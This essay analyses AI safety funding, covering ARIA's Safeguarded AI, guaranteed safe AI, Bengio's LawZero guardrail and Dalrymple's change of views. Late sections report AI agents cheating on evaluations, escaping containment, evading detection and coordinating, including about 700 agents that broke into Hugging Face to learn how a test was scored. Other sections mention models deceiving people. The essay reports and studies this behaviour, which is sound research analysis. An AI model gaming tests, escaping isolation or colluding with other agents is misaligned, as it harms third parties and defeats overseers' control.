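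The same progress makes good modelling languages and trustworthy specifications more valuable, because people can use them far more often when proofs are easy to produce. This supports ARIA's decision to move the money into tooling, but the tooling may not have needed £18m more, since AI can also help write the tools and companies that sell coding agents have their own reasons to build them.

Grants therefore seem to add most where companies have little reason to act. A company might pay to verify its own product, but it has less reason to write an open specification that its competitors can use, or to fund attacks on its own proofs and publish the results. ARIA requires the tooling to be open source and has an independent red team, both of which companies have little reason to provide themselves.

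AI companies will also get some of the benefit. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier developers want difficult new tasks for training their models, and that they could use the toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning. He saw this as good for everyone, because a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests and better models would make the tools more useful. A funder worried about the pace of AI progress might see this help to AI companies as a drawback.

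### Comparing this with prosaic alignment research

Dalrymple essentially argued in 2024 that guaranteed safe AI was neglected. The Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 100 people work on it full-time. The lower end looks too low because ARIA alone lists 22 theory projects, but even 100 people is a small field. A field this small may have good unfunded projects, but it may also be small because most researchers looked at it and judged it unpromising, which is roughly how Dalrymple described the prevailing view.

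The two approaches could also fail in different ways. Much prosaic research concentrates on extracting what a model has actually learned, but according to the review, guaranteed safe AI does not depend on solving that problem. It depends instead on finding the right concepts for describing the world formally. A funder who is unsure which problem is harder has some reason to support work on both.

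The British government funds both kinds of research. Dalrymple's thesis described ARIA's work as complementing the work of the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute would directly inform policy, while ARIA would fund fundamental research that might open up new options in three to ten years. The government has also set up a fund for research on four AI safety and security challenges, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Waiting ten years for results is harder to justify if AI improves quickly, and Dalrymple gave the need for earlier impact as one reason for turning to software.

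Prosaic research has also affected ARIA's decisions. Dalrymple cited evaluations by METR to support the cancellation. METR is a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If he was right about where AI was heading, those evaluations helped to stop ARIA from spending £18m on something it would soon get anyway. That benefit would not show up in a count of papers or safer models.

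Interpretability is hard to separate from guaranteed safe AI because one project can involve both. Tegmark and Liu used interpretability to extract a program from a network that adds numbers, then used formal verification to prove the program correct. A grant for that project could count towards either approach.

Safeguarded AI may depend on prosaic alignment research succeeding. Ammann acknowledges in her thesis that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. She plans to monitor whether current alignment methods keep working as models become more capable, and whether frontier models are likely to stay reasonably steerable through 2030. An untrustworthy model could do particular damage by helping people write a specification that leaves something out, because the checker would still accept a valid proof that a system meets the incomplete specification.

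Adding up the grants made by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project would show where money has gone, but not where the next pound should go. That depends on the best project that still lacks funding. Funders may be turning away excellent proposals in a field with a large budget, while a field with a small budget may be short of people who can do the work.

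ARIA's recent record gives mixed evidence on whether money or good proposals are scarcer. In May 2026 it still had unallocated money for applications, and its rolling cybersecurity call lets it make no awards in a given round, which suggests that good proposals may be scarcer. But it chose eight projects after planning for three to six teams. A donor deciding between the two fields would learn more from the strongest proposals that each funder rejected for lack of money than from either field's total budget.

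## Why Yoshua Bengio and David Dalrymple changed course

Yoshua Bengio and David Dalrymple, who helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, have since changed their plans. Bengio is building an AI that estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, without proving anything about the action. Dalrymple still wants proofs, but no longer expects them to be the main defence against dangerous AI. They also disagree about the danger. Dalrymple puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%, while Bengio says humanity is "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

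### Bengio's guardrail

Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI in 2024. That August, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he argued that the law should require safety tests but that tests are not enough. He wanted a system that could put an upper bound on the probability of harm from each action just before an AI takes it.

The guardrail would hold many theories of how the world works and update the probability of each as data arrive. For every proposed action, it would take the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory and block the action if that exceeds a set limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a grid controller proposes to open a switch. Under one theory, which has a 99.5% probability, the chance of a blackout is 1 in a million. Under another, which has a 0.5% probability, it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about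 1 in 20,000, so a rule based on the average would allow the action. The guardrail would block it, as long as a theory with a 0.5% probability counts as plausible.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived limits on the probability of harm under the true theory. Using these limits doesn't require knowing which theory is true, but the true theory must be among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions for such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Caution also has a practical drawback, because the more theories count as plausible, the more likely it is that one of them will imply that a harmless action is dangerous.

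In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a broader design called Scientist AI, and in June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Scientist AI is supposed to be non-agentic, which means it answers questions about what is likely to be true and has no goals of its own. It could still be used to check AI agents, by estimating the probability that an agent's action is harmful and blocking the action if that probability passes a threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

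This approach keeps the numerical limit on harm and the check before each action, and its cautious version still does not rely on a single model of the world. It drops the auditable world model and the proof certificate, so people would have to trust a large trained network's estimates. But the network might be able to assess actions that nobody can formally specify, such as giving medical advice.

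A gatekeeper like this is useless if it lies. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a team led by Bengio argues that the right training makes systematic lying very unlikely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main features of the training. The predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can explain what people write without adopting their aims. And the training never rewards it for the real-world effects of its answers. To cause serious harm deliberately, it would have to lie in a coordinated way across many answers, which the training penalises.

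The result depends on assumptions that LawZero has proposed experiments to test. It covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero acknowledges that the result does not cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. Honest mistakes matter a lot for a gatekeeper because each one could let a harmful action through.

LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly US$30m from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* that a Gates Foundation grant then took the total above US$35m. The Logic later reported that LawZero had roughly 40 staff and hoped to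 reach 100 within a year.

In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300m (US$216m) from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The full amount would be more than twice the budget of Safeguarded AI, so whether guaranteed safe AI now looks poorly funded depends largely on whether LawZero counts as part of it.

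### Dalrymple's three reasons

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in July 2026 that his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe had been "in the 70s" in 2022 and was now under 5%. By January 2026 it had dropped from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. These figures leave out some bad outcomes, such as a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power, to which he gives a 20–30% chance.

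Since handing Safeguarded AI over to Ammann and becoming its technical adviser, Dalrymple has worked mainly on how to make AI systems wise.

His most controversial reason is that language models seem to him to have learned what is good. As a child, he believed that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. It learned the board game Go without studying human games, then beat the version that had studied them, which suggested that an AI could become dangerously capable without learning human values.

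Language models, by contrast, start from human writing. In a January 2026 debate with Gabriel Alfour, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, Dalrymple argued that the most efficient way to make AI capable involves learning almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. He also cited experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to write insecure code started praising Hitler. He inferred that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one axis, so training a model in one virtue should improve the others.

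Dalrymple has also given up on the international agreement about gatekeepers that his programme was meant to encourage. He changed his mind partly because of a Reuters report in late 2025 about a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He thinks the chance that the project will succeed makes a slowdown agreement unattractive, even if it ultimately fails. In Vals and davidad, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he added that open models were spreading and that politicians had lost interest in AI safety since 2023. He still thinks the US and China could agree to limit public access to the most dangerous capabilities.

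There have been some signs of renewed interest since then. The Korea Times reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun work on a standards body, and that the president of the European Commission would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to "pace the frontier". But the same week, Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". None of this is an agreement to use gatekeepers, so Dalrymple's pessimism still seems reasonable.

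Dalrymple's remaining reason is timing. In 2022, he predicted that the tools would take 5 to 10 years, while the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. Dalrymple says the work is on schedule for 2027, but he thinks the tools would need to be ready now to stop anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

The first two reasons are connected, because Dalrymple thinks progress on alignment has made governments less willing to slow down AI development. A government that expects to keep control of its own AI has more to fear from a rival that cheats on an agreement to slow down. If governments share his optimism and it turns out to be mistaken, they will have passed up an agreement they needed.

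### Why he still backs formal tools

Dalrymple expects the future to contain many aligned AIs and some rogue ones. He hopes the aligned AIs will form a coalition, which he thinks they can do only if they can prove things to one another. For example, one agent could send another a program with a proof that the program leaks no data. He also wants the coalition to produce formally verified operating systems for phones and computers.

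Proofs would also catch honest mistakes. Dalrymple told Alfour that he would not rely on current Claude models in critical systems unless they had to use formal verification tools. This is a good argument for the tools even if he is right to be optimistic about alignment, because a well-meaning AI can still write buggy code.

The argument for the coalition is weaker. A proof that a program leaks no data does not show that the agent that wrote it is trustworthy. A rogue agent could supply good software for months and then betray its partners in some other way. So proofs could make particular exchanges safer, but the coalition would need another way to decide whom to admit. Dalrymple also acknowledges that he has no detailed account of how the coalition would start.

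He expects more of the money for this work to come from organisations closely associated with AI, and thinks it should. Otherwise, he told Vals, taxpayers have to pay to reduce harms that the AI industry causes. That is a fair argument about who *ought* to pay, but companies often don't volunteer to pay for the harm they do to others. Without a tax, a liability rule or a commercial reason to contribute, they may leave the work undone. His expectation also doesn't match LawZero's latest funding, which comes from two governments.

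### How strong is his evidence?

Alfour, whose projects aim to slow AI development, argued in the January debate that if models had really discovered what is good, they should help settle hard questions about abortion, eugenics or extreme concentrations of power. He finds that they give contradictory answers depending on the prompt, and that they regularly lie to him in ordinary use. He also pointed out that nobody has meaningful data on what happens when Claude gets a lot of power, and that a person can talk well about morality and still be a terrible dictator.

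Dalrymple accepts that models often deceive people. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in exams. He thinks much of the deception comes from training that rewards models for passing tests, and that it will fade as companies learn to do less of that training. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because he can treat good behaviour as a sign of what a model is really like and bad behaviour as a side effect of training.

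Alfour's most serious objection is that Dalrymple gathered his evidence largely by talking to models. Alfour argued that people who spend thousands of hours with anything absorb its associations and tastes, and that someone who stops noticing a model's deceptions may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Dalrymple partly agreed. He said he would have avoided language models if his only aim had been to protect his judgement, and he wants some people to remain uninfluenced by them.

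Dalrymple does not think existing benchmarks measure what he has seen. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he can't transfer his evidence to anyone else, and that listeners would be wrong to change their minds just because he is convinced. In 2022, Andrew Critch, a researcher with similar philosophical views, also had an estimate between 70% and 80%. Dalrymple says their conversations have helped lower Critch's estimate, but he would say only that it is now below 50%.

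Dalrymple divides his 5% risk estimate into five dangers of about 1% each, one of which is that he is wrong about AI becoming wise. If being wrong would take the risk back to 70%, he must be more than 98% sure he is right to put that danger at 1%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that he was wrong would put the total risk at about 11%, and someone who thought there was a 30% chance would put it at about 24%.

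An attack in July 2026 is also direct evidence against part of his argument. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an evaluation was scored. That fits Dalrymple's view that rewarding models for test scores teaches them to cheat, but companies had not corrected the problem before it did real harm.

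Dalrymple argued that if 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. If the agents' decisions are independent, the chance of at least 11 defecting on the same day is about 2 in 10²⁸. But in the Hugging Face attack, about 58% of the agents joined in. They were all OpenAI agents that could influence one another, so their decisions were far from independent. Dalrymple wants a coalition to include models from different companies, but the attack casts doubt on his claim that different system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) would probably provide enough diversity.

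Bengio draws a different lesson from such behaviour. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, he described agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Dalrymple thinks that learning from human writing starts models off slightly good, while LawZero thinks imitating people can also give them human drives that their developers never wanted. Both could be partly right, but neither effect shows how a much more capable system would behave. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

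### What a change of mind can show

Dalrymple's account of why he abandoned Safeguarded AI's original strategy shows that the strategy depended on international agreement and enough time, and others can check whether either is likely. His account is much weaker evidence that AI is becoming good, because he can't share most of what convinced him.

Dalrymple spent years planning to contain AI and now trusts it more, but he has returned to a belief he held from 1999 until about 2012, so he may have needed less evidence than a lifelong sceptic would. Another reason for caution is that Bengio admits, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), that he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. Both men now have new research programmes to promote, so their arguments matter more than their reputations.

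Dalrymple still thinks engineers could contain a superintelligence for 20 or 30 years and use it for narrow tasks whose specifications people can audit, so he has not concluded that guaranteed safe AI is technically impossible. His departure is therefore evidence against relying on everyone to adopt gatekeepers, but it provides little evidence about whether the proofs would work.

### What follows for funding

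If Dalrymple is right about alignment, prosaic research has been more successful than he expected. He thinks more of it would reduce the risk further, and in a better-coordinated world he would pause AI development for about 12 years to develop enough of these techniques to cut the risk to about 2%. But he also thinks AI will soon be able to do much of this research, and that companies will pay for alignment because misaligned products don't sell. For both reasons, a grant for making ordinary models behave better would add less to what would happen anyway. There would be a stronger case for funding ways to protect people from misuse and rogue AI, including verified software.

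If he is wrong, researchers urgently need to find out before AI systems gain much more power. That favours evaluations and interpretability, especially work that could reveal a model that only seems wise. Clear evidence of such a model might also revive interest in an international agreement. Gatekeepers would be more valuable too, but his being wrong about alignment would not make the tools arrive sooner or persuade anyone to use them.

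Verified software is useful whether or not Dalrymple is right about alignment, because a secure operating system is harder to break into whatever the attacker's motives. Gatekeepers for frontier AI are a riskier investment. They matter most if Dalrymple is wrong about alignment, and could make a large difference only if he is also wrong about timing or international agreement.
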